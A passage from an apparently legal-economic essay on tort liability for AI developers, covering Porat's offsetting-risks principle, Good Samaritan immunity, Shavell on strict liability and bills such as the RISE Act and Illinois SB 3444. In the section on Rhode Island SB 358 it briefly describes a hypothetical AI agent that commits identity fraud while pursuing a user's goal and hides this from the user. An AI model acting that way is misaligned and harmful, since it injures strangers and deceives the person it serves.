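If courts and doctors never made mistakes, the overcharge would do no harm, because the doctor would choose treatment B and owe nothing. Porat accepts this, so his economic case depends on courts or doctors making mistakes.

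Suppose that treatment B costs 150 more to administer than treatment A but lowers the risk by only 100, so A is now the right choice. If the doctor thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would mistakenly find negligence, choosing A carries an expected liability of 200 (40% of 500), and paying the extra 150 for B is cheaper. Under Porat's rule, the expected liability would be only 40, and the doctor would choose A.

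The distortion is greatest when the two treatments are almost equally risky. If their risks differ by only 5, the patient has little reason to care which one the doctor picks, but a doctor who guesses wrong may still have to pay for the whole injury. The doctor may therefore spend far more than 5 finding out which treatment is safer. If liability were limited to 5, the doctor would spend no more than 2.5, because a random guess would be wrong only half the time.

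Doctors may also choose worse treatments because they are harder to sue over. A cesarean delivery can reduce a woman's chance of having another baby, but that harm may take years to appear and is hard to trace to the doctor. If something goes wrong in a vaginal delivery, the parents can more easily blame the doctor for not operating. Porat argues that smaller damages would make doctors less inclined to operate merely to avoid being sued.

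He applies the same arithmetic to a driver who rushes a wounded passenger to the hospital and hits a pedestrian. If speeding raised the risk to pedestrians by 500 and lowered the risk to the passenger by 400, the driver was careless and would pay one-fifth of the pedestrian's loss. This case is closer to the dispute about AI because one person benefits and another is hurt.

Porat is least confident about reducing damages when the conduct raises the risk to one person and lowers it for another. A patient might favor the reduction before treatment begins, since defensive medicine raises patients' fees and worsens their care. A pedestrian has no such reason, and would always prefer that drivers be as cautious as possible and pay in full. Porat therefore proposes a compromise: courts would reduce damages only when the same person faced both the risk that rose and the risk that fell. An AI developer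 could not then claim the reduction against a stranger.

### Doctors and drivers

Porat and the economist Robert Cooter had already made a broader argument for lower damages. In a 2006 article, they asked whether doctors should pay less than drivers for the same injury, and concluded that they often should. Hylton (2006), in *Liability Externalities and the Law*, summarizes their model and responds to it. The model says that an actor has the right incentives when

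m − qd = b − ph

where m is what the actor gains from one more unit of the activity, q is the chance of having to pay damages, and d is the amount of those damages. On the other side, b is the benefit to other people, p is the chance of harm, and h is the size of the harm. The condition makes the actor's own expected gain equal to everyone else's.

An example with invented figures shows how this leads to different damages for doctors and drivers. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a $100,000 injury and escapes liability half the time. The expected harm is $1,000, and the chance of paying is 0.5%. Cooter and Porat set both m and b at zero for driving, since nobody pays drivers for their effect on others and that effect is all risk. The driver's damages should then be $200,000, because a 0.5% chance of paying that amount equals the expected harm. Now suppose a flaw in the market makes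 one more treatment worth $700 more to other people than the doctor earns from it. The doctor's expected payment should be $1,000 minus $700, or $300, so damages should be $60,000.

This model comes closer to the argument for AI developers than the Offsetting Risks Principle because it counts the value of the activity itself. But its terms describe only one more unit of the activity. In an ordinary market, the last customer pays about as much as the service is worth to that customer, so m equals b even if earlier customers paid less than it was worth to them. Consumer surplus alone therefore does not justify reducing damages in this model. A developer would have to show benefits that market demand does not reflect, such as gains to third parties.

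Hylton doubts that doctors can show this. Most patients know that treatment is worth more to them than it costs, and he knows of no evidence that demand for medical care understates its value. He adds that food also keeps people able to work and support their families, so if medicine has large external benefits, food should too. He is willing to believe that both do, but only for the most basic goods and services.

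He also thinks Cooter and Porat treat drivers too harshly. Drivers gain something from their own trips, so m is not zero. Their presence also helps protect other travelers from robbers, who have long preyed on people on empty roads. And the risks drivers impose on one another are reciprocal. He therefore sees no reason to charge drivers for more than the harm they cause.

Hylton's comments on care are more important for AI. Cooter and Porat discuss an obstetrician who mistakenly chooses a cesarean with a 10% chance of a loss of 300 over a vaginal birth with a 10% chance of a loss of 200. They would award 100, the difference between the two losses, instead of 300. Hylton objects that the obstetrician still has to perform the operation safely. If damages cover only the difference between methods, the doctor may have too little reason to be careful after choosing one. A flat discount on an AI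 developer's damages would weaken the developer's reason to be careful in a similar way.

Hylton would prefer that courts analyze causation more rigorously and make fewer mistakes, for instance by appointing neutral medical experts. Fewer mistakes would reduce the problem that Porat describes, but better analysis of causation might not lead to an award of 100, which makes sense only as an average over many patients. A woman injured by the cesarean had a 90% chance of avoiding any injury in a vaginal birth, so the choice of method probably caused her entire loss.

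### Objections from practice and from principle

According to Porat, Shmueli's *Offsetting Risks in Tort Law* (2009) criticizes the principle mainly as difficult to implement. One reply is that courts already have to compare the two risks to decide whether the doctor was careless. But to find fault, a court needs to know only whether the careful choice was worth its cost. To set damages under Porat's principle, it must also estimate the ratio between the risks, which is much more sensitive to error. If the risk of treatment B was 450 rather than 400, the doctor was still careless, but the proper award falls from 1,000 to 500.

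Porat would accept an approximation. *Offsetting risks* proposes that legislatures give courts a menu of damages to choose from. For cases of uncertain causation, he similarly suggests that a court might pick from no liability, 25%, 50%, 75% and full liability. Juries already estimate percentages when a plaintiff was partly at fault. A menu simplifies the decision, but a court that cannot tell whether the right share is 20% or 60% will still have trouble choosing.

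The philosopher Jules Coleman, in *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012), rejects the principle even where the numbers are certain. Porat calls it a misalignment when courts count both the increased and the reduced risk in deciding how careful someone should have been, but only the increased risk in setting damages. Coleman replies that these two decisions were never meant to match in that sense. A plaintiff in a negligence case proves that the defendant owed her a duty of care, and that breaking it caused her harm. These facts give her the right to demand repair, and her loss determines how much. The passenger's good fortune does not change what the driver did to the pedestrian. Coleman allows that it may be relevant to whether the driver deserves punishment, and that the driver might ask the passenger to help pay.

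Porat expected opposition from advocates of corrective justice, who hold that a wrongdoer must repair the wrong done to the victim. He recommends the principle only to those who think tort law should mainly promote efficiency or social welfare. Coleman leaves the economics to others. They therefore disagree about the purpose of damages, and better estimates of risk would not resolve that disagreement.

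The way courts decide fault supports a stronger reply to Coleman. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.*, a 1940 New Hampshire case, a telephone customer suffered nervous shock after a loud noise came through the line. The court found no negligence, because protecting customers from the noise would have exposed bystanders to a greater risk of electrocution. The customer received nothing because of a benefit to other people. *Offsetting Benefits* (Porat and Posner, 2014) points out that such benefits can defeat a claim completely, but do not reduce it at all if they fall slightly short of justifying the conduct. Coleman can answer that the telephone company did not wrong the customer, whereas a careless injurer does wrong the victim. That explains why the law has a threshold, but victims on either side of it may have suffered the same injury from almost the same conduct.

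### What American courts already deduct

American law allows deductions for benefits within narrow limits. Under section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a court may reduce damages if the wrongful conduct also conferred a special benefit on the same interest of the plaintiff that it harmed, and if the reduction is equitable. The commentary explains that a wrongdoer should not be able to force a benefit on someone and then charge for it.

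Porat and Posner cite cases on both sides of this line. In *Guenther v. Novartis* (2013), a drug meant to prevent bone fractures harmed a woman's jaw and teeth, and she sued the company for not warning her adequately. A federal court in Florida allowed the company a deduction for the drug's good effect on her condition. In *Read v. Webster* (1921), a Vermont landowner sued someone who had flooded his land. The water froze, and the owner cut the ice and sold it at a profit. The court refused to subtract that profit from the damage to his property.

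Courts do not apply the test consistently, partly because nobody has clearly defined what counts as an interest. After a failed sterilization, for example, most courts subtract the emotional rewards of raising a child from the financial cost, although money and affection seem to be different interests.

Courts are much less willing to reduce damages when the benefits go to people other than the victim. If a drug's unexpected side effects injure some patients and help others, Porat and Posner think a court would be unlikely to reduce the injured patients' damages. In a 1986 case, a prisoner who had murdered another prisoner argued that he should not have to reimburse the government for the funeral, because the death had saved it the much larger cost of housing the victim. The court made him pay the full amount.

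One rule may indirectly account for gains to strangers. When a careless captain causes a collision that blocks a river, the owner of the damaged ship can recover, but businesses that lose only money usually cannot. A common explanation is that other businesses, such as trucking companies, gain what the river traffic loses. The same reasoning fits some cyberattacks. When hackers shut down an online store, its customers may buy from a competitor.

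Porat and Posner would replace the same-interest test with two conditions. The benefit must be a net gain to society, not one offset by someone else's loss. The wrongful act must also have made the benefit more likely at the time it was committed. If a driver breaks the leg of a traveler heading to the airport, and the plane the traveler misses then crashes, the driver gets no deduction, because car accidents do not generally protect people from plane crashes. Even when both conditions hold, a court should consider whether it can measure the benefit and whether a deduction would discourage people from creating it. Porat and Posner favor more deductions than courts now allow, but they find that the case for one is rarely very strong.

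They also describe a way to charge the wrongdoer only for the net loss while still compensating the victim in full. If an act costs the victim 100 and gives someone else 80, the wrongdoer could pay the victim 100 and recover 80 from the person who gained. Coleman similarly suggests that the driver ask the passenger for help. But the law rarely gives wrongdoers such a claim, and a developer whose model protected thousands of organizations would have to find and sue them all.

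### A model that finds software flaws

An AI model that finds flaws in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Suppose a developer can open such a model to everyone at once, or let only vetted defenders use it for the first 90 days. Vetting would cost $5 million. Large organizations would pass and have access under either plan, but small ones would have to wait under the second. The following figures are invented and based on the assumption that the two plans have the same effects after the 90 days.

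| Expected losses over 90 days | Open to everyone at once | Vetted defenders first | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that use the model | $60 million | $0 | $0 |
| Other attacks on small organizations | $55 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Other attacks on large organizations | $200 million | $200 million | $500 million |
| Total | $315 million | $300 million | $600 million |

Opening the model at once adds $15 million of expected losses compared with vetting it first, which would cost $5 million. A court applying the Learned Hand test would therefore find the developer negligent for skipping the vetting. If every victim of an attack that used the model sued and won, the developer would expect to pay $60 million, four times the harm its carelessness added. Under the Offsetting Risks Principle, the developer would get credit for the $45 million of losses that small organizations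 avoided by repairing their software sooner. It would then owe a quarter of each loss, so a clinic with $2 million of ruined equipment would collect $500,000.

To reach that figure, the court would have to measure several things that nobody can observe directly.

- It would need to know which attacks used the model, and whether the attackers could have done the same damage with another one.
- It would need to count the break-ins that small organizations avoided, which nobody reports.
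- It would have to ask where the thwarted attackers went next. If they broke into other organizations instead, much of the $45 million merely moved from one victim to another, and Porat and Posner would not credit it.
- It would have to choose the careful alternative. If 30 days of vetting would have been enough, small organizations would have waited for a shorter time, and the developer's credit would be smaller.

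The result depends heavily on the second estimate. If small organizations avoided only $30 million of losses, the developer owes half, and the clinic gets $1 million. If they avoided $54 million, the developer owes a tenth, and the clinic gets $200,000. If they avoided $56 million, vetting would have cost more than it saved, so the developer was not negligent and owes nothing. Under present law, the clinic's award would drop from $2 million to zero as the estimate rose from $54 million to $56 million. Porat's principle makes that drop much smaller, but it also makes the award depend on the estimate in cases where the developer was clearly at fault.

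Strict liability would not solve this problem, although Hylton observes that it leads the obstetrician to the right choice. The obstetrician would pay for injuries from either kind of birth and so would weigh the two risks properly. The developer would still misjudge an open release because, as Ramakrishnan points out, strict liability does not account for how the release helps defenders.

Section 920 would do little to help the developer. If the clinic had used the model to repair another flaw, the developer could argue that the repair protected the same equipment and ask for a deduction. It could not ask for a deduction based on repairs at other clinics. Porat's compromise leads to the same result because it requires both risks to fall on the same person.

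Even under Porat's full principle, the developer gets credit for much less than the argument from uncaptured benefit requires. Compared with no release at all, opening the model at once prevents $345 million of losses and causes $60 million. A developer that could subtract all the losses it prevented from those it caused would owe nothing. But the careful plan would also have prevented $300 million of those losses by protecting large organizations. The developer therefore gets credit only for the $45 million of prevented losses that depended on its careless choice.

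The same limit applies to the programming tutor. If its developer carelessly leaves out a filter, the developer can get credit under the principle only for avoiding risks that the filter would have created. The millions of ordinary lessons do not count, because a tutor with the filter would also have taught them.

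## The case for legal protection, from Good Samaritan laws to AI bills

A clinic harmed by a developer's careless release still collects part of its loss under Porat's principle, but an immunity would leave it with nothing from the developer. American legislatures have long granted immunity to people who help others without pay, and some lawmakers now propose it for companies that build AI.

### Emergency helpers

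American judges do not generally require anyone to help a stranger, but anyone who does help must use reasonable care. A driver who stops at a car crash and makes an injury worse may therefore owe large damages that they would have avoided by driving past. States began to pass Good Samaritan laws in 1959, and every state now has one. These laws limit or remove the liability of people who give unpaid help in emergencies.

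California broadened its Good Samaritan law after a rescuer was sued. Lisa Torti had pulled Alexandra Van Horn from a crashed car, fearing that it would catch fire. Van Horn became paralyzed and sued, alleging that Torti had moved her carelessly and unnecessarily. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the California Supreme Court ruled that the law covered only medical care, so Torti had no immunity. Within eight months, lawmakers extended the law to nonmedical help.

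Under the California Legislature's 2009 amendment, an ordinary bystander has immunity on four conditions.

- The bystander acts in good faith.
- Nobody pays for the help.
- The help takes place at the scene of an emergency, and not somewhere that usually offers medical care.
- The bystander does not commit gross negligence or willful or wanton misconduct.

Gross negligence is much worse than ordinary carelessness. StatPearls, a medical reference work, defines it as a conscious and voluntary disregard of the need for reasonable care that is likely to cause grave injury. Good Samaritan laws would normally protect a bystander who ties a tourniquet badly, but not one who attempts surgery with a pocketknife while drunk.

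A few other states, including Kansas and Kentucky, appear to protect laypeople only if they have taken a first aid course. Almost all Good Samaritan laws exclude doctors who accept any payment, and they generally do not cover doctors who already had a duty to treat the patient.

The emergency requirement can exclude even unpaid and badly needed work. Some California doctors were declining to volunteer among homeless people because they feared lawsuits, and a state senator asked whether officially declaring a shelter crisis would give them immunity. Bonta and Binsacca (2022), writing for the state attorney general's office, concluded that a declaration alone would not, because the law applies only where someone needs immediate medical attention.

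### Why unpaid rescuers get special treatment

The economic explanation begins with the fact that rescuers usually cannot charge for their help. In *Altruism in Law and Economics* (1977), Landes and Posner imagine that A sees a flowerpot about to fall on B, a stranger. Shouting a warning would save B's life, a large external benefit, but the two have no time to agree on a price.

The law could make B pay a reward, but someone would have to work out how much. Landes and Posner give the example of a rescue worth $10 to B that deserves a $1 reward, where assessing the reward costs $100. If B had to cover that cost, B might take excessive precautions to avoid needing a rescue. The law could instead punish people who fail to help, but that would discourage people from going to places where a stranger might need them, such as a beach, and so might reduce the number of potential rescuers.

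Landes and Posner suggest that altruism is often a cheaper way to bring about rescues. If A values a dollar in B's hands at only one cent, and B's life is worth $300,000, saving B is still worth $3,000 to A, which far outweighs the effort of a shout.

Liability can easily change A's decision. Suppose A has to drag B out of the way, with a 1% chance of carelessly causing a $500,000 injury. The expected liability is $5,000, which exceeds the $3,000 that A gains from helping, so A doesn't help. Society loses a rescue worth $295,000 after subtracting the expected injury. A business in the same position could add $5,000 to its price to cover the liability, but A isn't charging B for the rescue.

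Landes and Posner find that when rescues are expensive, the law lets rescuers collect payment rather than relying on altruism. A doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can collect the standard fee, and a ship that saves another ship's cargo can claim a reward. Salvage companies usually compete, and one that regularly gave away costly services might not survive. These payments fit with the rule that paid rescuers lose Good Samaritan protection, since they can use the fee to buy insurance.

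Immunity is simpler to administer than a reward because nobody has to estimate what the rescue was worth. But its value to the rescuer depends on the harm it excuses, not on the good the rescuer does. It therefore gives the most relief to the clumsiest rescuers, which is one reason to exclude gross negligence.

Judges had already found a way to encourage rescue with less burden on the person in danger. Hylton discusses *Eckert v. Long Island Railroad* (1871), in which a man died while throwing a child clear of a train. The railroad argued that he had caused his own death by stepping onto the track. The court held that a rescuer's claim survives unless the attempt was rash or reckless. That rule put the loss on a railroad that may have been careless, whereas Good Samaritan laws put it on the person the rescuer was trying to help.

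### Volunteers and donated food

Congress extended similar protection to ongoing charitable work in the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997. The act covers people who volunteer for nonprofits and governments, but not for gross negligence or recklessness. A volunteer can therefore be immune even from a claim by a stranger, such as a spectator injured by a youth coach.

Two limits in the act protect such strangers. The act doesn't shield the nonprofit itself, so the spectator can still seek payment from the organization. It also doesn't cover harm that volunteers cause while driving, so a pedestrian can still sue a volunteer who runs a red light while delivering meals.

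The Bill Emerson Good Samaritan Food Donation Act of 1996 protects companies that donate food. A supermarket that gives apparently wholesome food to a charity in good faith is not liable if the food makes someone sick, unless the supermarket committed gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The act defines gross negligence as conduct that the donor knew was likely to harm someone's health. A 2023 amendment lets charities charge the people they feed a reduced price that covers no more than costs such as handling and distribution.

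The food donation law is a better precedent for AI companies than the rescue laws. It protects large businesses, does not require an emergency and covers decisions that managers have time to consider. Donors may also benefit, since they can save on disposal costs and claim tax deductions. But the protected product is still a gift, and the people most likely to fall ill are those who received it.

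### Whether protection produces more help

The evidence that these laws encourage people to help is mixed, and the best of it concerns a different kind of protection. StatPearls describes a survey of doctors in training, about half of whom had been present at a medical emergency outside work. Most said that worry about liability made them reluctant to help. After learning about Good Samaritan laws, most said this knowledge would have made them more likely to step in. The survey did not observe how the doctors actually behaved. Laypeople may worry less, since only 16% of participants in a study by Ross, Redman and Mapp feared a lawsuit over helping someone who was bleeding.

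Waisman (2013), in *Negligence, Responsibility, and the Clumsy Samaritan*, notes that critics widely regard Good Samaritan immunity as a failure at encouraging help, even though every state has adopted it. He suggests that it may have survived instead because many people find it unfair to make a well-meaning rescuer pay.

The results for volunteers are more favorable. Horwitz and Mead (2009), in *Letting Good Deeds Go Unpunished*, compared state immunity laws with national surveys of giving and volunteering. They found a large positive correlation between immunity and volunteering. This could be because immunity encourages people to volunteer, or because states with many volunteers are more likely to pass such laws.

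Some drug overdose laws are also called Good Samaritan laws, but they protect people who call for help against prosecution for drug possession, not against lawsuits over how they helped. *With a Little Help from My Friends*, by the economist Daniel Rees and colleagues, used death records from 1999 to 2014 to compare states before and after they changed their overdose laws. Laws that gave laypeople access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, were associated with 9% to 11% fewer opioid deaths. The estimated reduction for Good Samaritan laws was similar but not statistically significant.

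The strength of the protection seems to matter. *Good Samaritan laws and overdose mortality in the United States* compared laws that prevent arrest with laws that offer less protection, and found lower death rates only with those that prevent arrest. This makes sense, because a person with drugs in the room can expect the police to arrive within minutes. The threat of a lawsuit over a clumsy rescue is much more remote, and many bystanders don't know the law.

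AI companies employ lawyers who can tell them whether the law protects them, so immunity would probably affect their decisions more than it affects a passerby's decision to help. This includes decisions about how much to spend on safety and what to release.

### The argument for protecting AI developers

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, argues for protection on historical grounds in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025). He observes that innovative technologies are often those whose "tort liability exposure, for one reason or another, is limited." His examples include COVID vaccines, rocket launches, cell phone towers and social media, all of which have some form of legal waiver.

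Ball's most important example is software, which he credits with driving American growth for two decades. No general statute shields software from liability, but he says it is implicitly protected for several reasons. Most tort law deals with harm in the physical world, and intangible code is hard to connect to such harm. Lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care for programmers, and software companies disclaim liability in contracts that customers have to accept.

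Ball thinks this barrier is weakening. An appeals court allowed a suit against Snap in which the plaintiffs linked a high-speed crash to a filter that displayed the user's speed. Judges, juries and scholars built modern strict liability largely without legislation, so Ball warns that they could extend it to AI the same way. He considers it risky for developers to do nothing and hope the barrier holds.

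Ball's observation is weaker evidence than it first appears. He lists successful technologies that had limited liability, but not the ones that failed despite it or succeeded without it. American carmakers built an enormous industry despite facing negligence suits from injured drivers since 1916 and strict products liability since the 1960s. The causation may also run the other way, because a promising industry has more power to win a waiver from Congress.

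The waivers also differ in what victims can still recover. Launch companies must carry insurance or set aside money for claims by members of the public whom a rocket injures. A software contract that disclaims liability binds the customer who accepted it, but not a stranger. These examples support some limits on liability, but they don't show that innovation requires leaving strangers without compensation.

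Weil replies that worries about innovation are overstated. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, he argues, companies will have strong reasons to invest in it even if they have to pay for all the harm it causes. This answers the argument about uncaptured benefits only if developers capture enough of that value to make investing worthwhile.

Ball asks for protection with conditions. He doubts that users, including small businesses with little technical knowledge, should bear every risk, and he describes three possible bargains.

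- Developers could accept a central regulator, public or private, in exchange for a complete safe harbor or firm limits on liability. A safe harbor is a rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions.
- Companies or a standards body could define the best safety practices. A developer that followed them would have a safe harbor, and one that did not could still sell its product and take its chances in court.
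- AI systems could negotiate a contract for each commercial use. A florist might get generous coverage and a hospital much less, and developers who took part would have a shield against tort claims.

Ball admits that central regulators bring political problems and that courts tend to erode limits on liability over time. A more basic problem is how contracts would protect strangers. Ball says contracts could include money for third parties, but a reader replied under the essay that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured person with whom it has no contract. If the shield covered that person's claim, their compensation would depend on terms two other parties chose.

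He also excludes catastrophes from the contract system. He thinks liability gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent extreme losses, because managers tend to ignore such risks. He suggests technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power.

### Bills that would protect developers

Lawmakers have turned versions of these bargains into bills. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which would protect developers when licensed professionals use their products. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* argues that current rules "create barriers to innovation by exposing AI developers to legal risk."

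An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would give developers of frontier models legal protection if a catastrophe occurs. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, reprints a Wired report that OpenAI supports it. Before that, OpenAI had mostly opposed bills that would increase its liability, and several policy experts told Wired that this bill went further than others OpenAI had supported.

California's SB 813 comes closest to Ball's proposal for best practices. The 2025 version would have let the state attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models.

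| Bill | Claims it would limit | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Errors that occur while a licensed professional is using AI to serve a client | Publish detailed documents about the model and warn professionals of its known limits |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage | Publish safety and transparency reports |
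| SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | Personal injury and property damage | Obtain certification from an approved private organization |

These bills all require information or certification from the developer rather than unpaid work, so they are closer to a trade than to Good Samaritan protection.

The RISE Act gives the most detail about what a developer must do in exchange for protection. A developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations. It would also have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including those that users don't normally see. It could remove trade secrets only if they had nothing to do with safety, and it would have to explain each removal in writing. After releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw, it would have 30 days to update the documents. If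 it missed the deadline, it would lose protection for harm that the delay caused.

These documents could prevent some injuries. A doctor who knows that a tool often misses a certain tumor can order another test. But suppose the developer tested the tool carelessly and never found the flaw. If the doctor relied on the tool reasonably, the patient would have no malpractice claim against the doctor. The patient would also have no claim against the developer, because the bill removes protection only for recklessness, willful misconduct and certain claims such as fraud. The patient would bear a loss that the developer could have prevented with ordinary care.

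The bill could also affect strangers. It applies to errors that occur while a professional is serving a client, but its text does not limit the immunity to claims by that client. If an engineer uses AI to design a bridge that collapses, someone driving across it could lose the right to sue the developer. PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as still in committee.

SB 3444 would remove liability where the harm is greatest. A developer whose carelessness caused $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but could owe nothing if the damage reached $1.1 billion. Very large losses may be impossible to insure, and no company can pay without limit. These are better reasons for a cap on damages or a shared insurance fund than for complete immunity, since the largest AI companies could pay a $1 billion judgment.

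The bill described in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) would protect a developer only if it had published its safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The law would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

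Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, and it reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later, according to PPC Land. It was still in committee in April. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass because it was so lenient and Illinois has been a leader in regulating AI. California's legislature did not pass SB 813 in 2025.

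### Bills that would extend liability

Other bills would make developers easier to sue. Anthropic supported a competing Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would make a developer liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. According to Fortune, it would also require a public plan for safety and child protection, and a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people.

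Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases in which an AI system does something wrongful and no person is at fault. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through fraudulent e-mails and hides this from the user. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and there may not be one.

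To hold the developer liable under SB 358, the victims would instead have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, a court would presume that the AI system had whatever mental state the court would infer from similar human conduct, though the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

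Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. The bill would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would settle the question *Garcia* left open. Injured people could sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes a more recent discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

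SB 358 and SB 3444 show how far apart the proposals are. If an AI agent caused $2 billion of damage to strangers through conduct no user could have foreseen, even a careful developer would owe the full amount under SB 358, while a careless one could owe nothing under SB 3444.

### How far the Good Samaritan comparison carries

Defenders of immunity for AI developers can compare them to rescuers, since both create benefits they are not paid for, but Good Samaritan laws do not protect everyone in that position. A surgeon who charges $20,000 to save a life worth millions gives the patient a benefit far larger than the fee, and still owes damages for a careless operation. Frontier labs sell subscriptions and business services, so they resemble the surgeon more than the unpaid bystander.

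AI developers also have more time to prepare than Torti, who had to decide within moments whether to pull Van Horn from the car. They can test a model for months, consult experts and release it in stages. Ordinary carelessness is easier to excuse in a sudden emergency than in a planned product launch, and a duty of care is more likely to prevent harm when people have time to act on it.

A typical rescuer also does not create the danger. Hylton explains that the law generally does not require people to rescue others, but it makes exceptions, including one for people whose own conduct, careless or not, has put someone in peril. A lab whose model helps a thief empty a stranger's wallet has contributed to the danger, even if the model does good elsewhere.

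The largest difference is who gets hurt. Most people could one day need a rescuer, so they might reasonably agree in advance to give up claims over careless rescues if that led more people to help. Rescue usually satisfies Porat's compromise, because the person at risk from a careless rescue is also the one being rescued. The wallet's owner would have no similar reason to agree, since the model's benefits may all go to other people.

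The comparison works best for open-weight models. Their developers post the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download and run. A developer that charges nothing cannot raise its price to cover claims, and it may capture very little of the benefit. A university group that releases a model this way is in much the same position as a supermarket that gives away food.

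Suppose a small clinic downloads the free model to organize its records, and a flaw in the model deletes them. The clinic received the model as a gift and could have tested it and kept backups. Protecting the university from ordinary negligence claims would closely follow the food donation law. The university would still be liable for gross negligence, for example if it knew the flaw was likely to destroy medical records and said nothing.

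Suppose a criminal downloads the same model and uses it to attack a second clinic that has never used it. That clinic received no gift and had no chance to test the model. The Volunteer Protection Act is a better precedent for this case because it can block claims by strangers, but it still lets them sue the volunteer's organization. Immunity for the university would remove the only realistic defendant, since the criminal may be impossible to find. The risk may also last longer than the risk from a bad batch of food, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already copied.

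A company may give a model away to attract customers for its paid services, and it can use the revenue from those services to cover claims. Supermarkets keep their immunity even when donating food lowers their taxes, so some indirect gain need not rule out protection. But the case for protection weakens as the indirect revenue grows.

The European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, which applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, covers software but exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The RISE Act and SB 3444 do not distinguish between commercial and noncommercial activity, so a company could charge for its model and still qualify for immunity.

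## The case for full liability with separate payment for benefits

Lawmakers who want a university to release free models could give it a grant instead of immunity. The grant would help pay for the release, and a clinic harmed by one of the models could still sue. Supporters of this approach think harms and benefits need separate policies, with liability for the harms and public payment for the benefits.

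The argument for liability, taken from *Powell v. Fall*, is that a machine should be suppressed if its profits will not cover the damage it does. In that case, sparks from a traction engine, a steam-powered road vehicle, set fire to a farmer's haystack. The engine met the legal requirements of the time and its driver had not been careless, but the court still made the owner pay. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the court reasoned that the owner of a profitable machine ought to compensate the people it hurts.

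This reasoning depends on the owner's reward matching what the machine is worth to the public. The programming tutor in the first example earns $20 million, causes $30 million of harm and gives everyone else $80 million of benefit. It fails the court's test even though society is better off with it. A defender of full liability can keep the test and correct the reward by having the government pay the developer for the benefits that other people receive. The developer's income would then reflect the tutor's full value, and society would be better off without any product that still could not cover its damage.

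### Shavell's argument for strict liability

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives a modern economic version of this argument. He judges a rule by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the remaining harm and what they spend on care.

Suppose taking reasonable care on a car trip costs the driver 50, mostly in effort, and the trip still imposes 70 of expected harm on other people. The trip costs society 120, so the driver should make it only if it is worth more than that. A strictly liable driver bears both costs and makes the right choice. Under a negligence rule, a careful driver bears the 50 but owes nothing for the 70, so he makes every trip worth more than 50 to him. He would make a trip worth 80, for example, at a net loss to society of 40.

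Shavell replies to the common criticism that strict liability discourages useful activities. In this example, he says, it discourages only the trips worth between 50 and 120. Those trips cost more than they are worth, so less driving is a merit of the rule.

His other argument is that strict liability doesn't require courts to judge precautions they cannot see. A hunter who noticed hikers in the morning might shoot at a distant deer in the afternoon and hit one of them. The shot may have been careless given what the hunter knew, but a court is unlikely to learn about the earlier sighting. Under strict liability, the court has to establish only that the hunter caused the injury and how large the loss was. A frontier lab also makes many choices that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct, such as how long to investigate an odd test result.

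Negligence has a corresponding advantage in controlling victims' behavior. Suppose a walk along a busy road is worth 50 to a pedestrian, but requires precautions costing 10 and carries expected injury costs of 70. The pedestrian should stay home, and will under negligence, because careful drivers would owe nothing for an injury. Under strict liability, a careful pedestrian can expect full compensation and so has a financial reason to go.

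Shavell considers this a minor problem because people try to avoid being hurt whether or not someone will compensate them. He makes an exception for harm to property, which matters for AI. A person who expects full repayment for stolen cryptocurrency has less reason to keep it offline. Shavell would let courts hold victims responsible for their own carelessness, which might include using a weak password but probably not keeping a large sum in an online wallet.

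Shavell mainly criticizes the American rule that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities applies only if the activity is uncommon. Whether strict liability would make one blasting company safer does not depend on how many other companies blast, and the rule exempts more harm if many do. He would rather exempt the few people who keep poisonous snakes than the millions who drive near cyclists, though he would prefer to exempt neither. He found no similar requirement in any other country he examined, and concludes that the advisers who drafted the first *Restatement of Torts* in 1938 devised the American rule.

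Ramakrishnan expects frontier models to become too common to qualify for strict liability. On Shavell's view, their spread would make strict liability more important. But he would keep the American test's other requirement, that an activity remains highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. An AI model that only writes birthday cards would not meet that requirement, so his argument does not support strict liability for every AI product.

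### Adding a subsidy

The driving example leaves out benefits to third parties, so Shavell also imagines a blasting company that causes $5,000 of harm on each job and gives outsiders $1,000 of benefit, perhaps because its new employees are less likely to commit crimes. The company should face a net charge of $4,000 per job.

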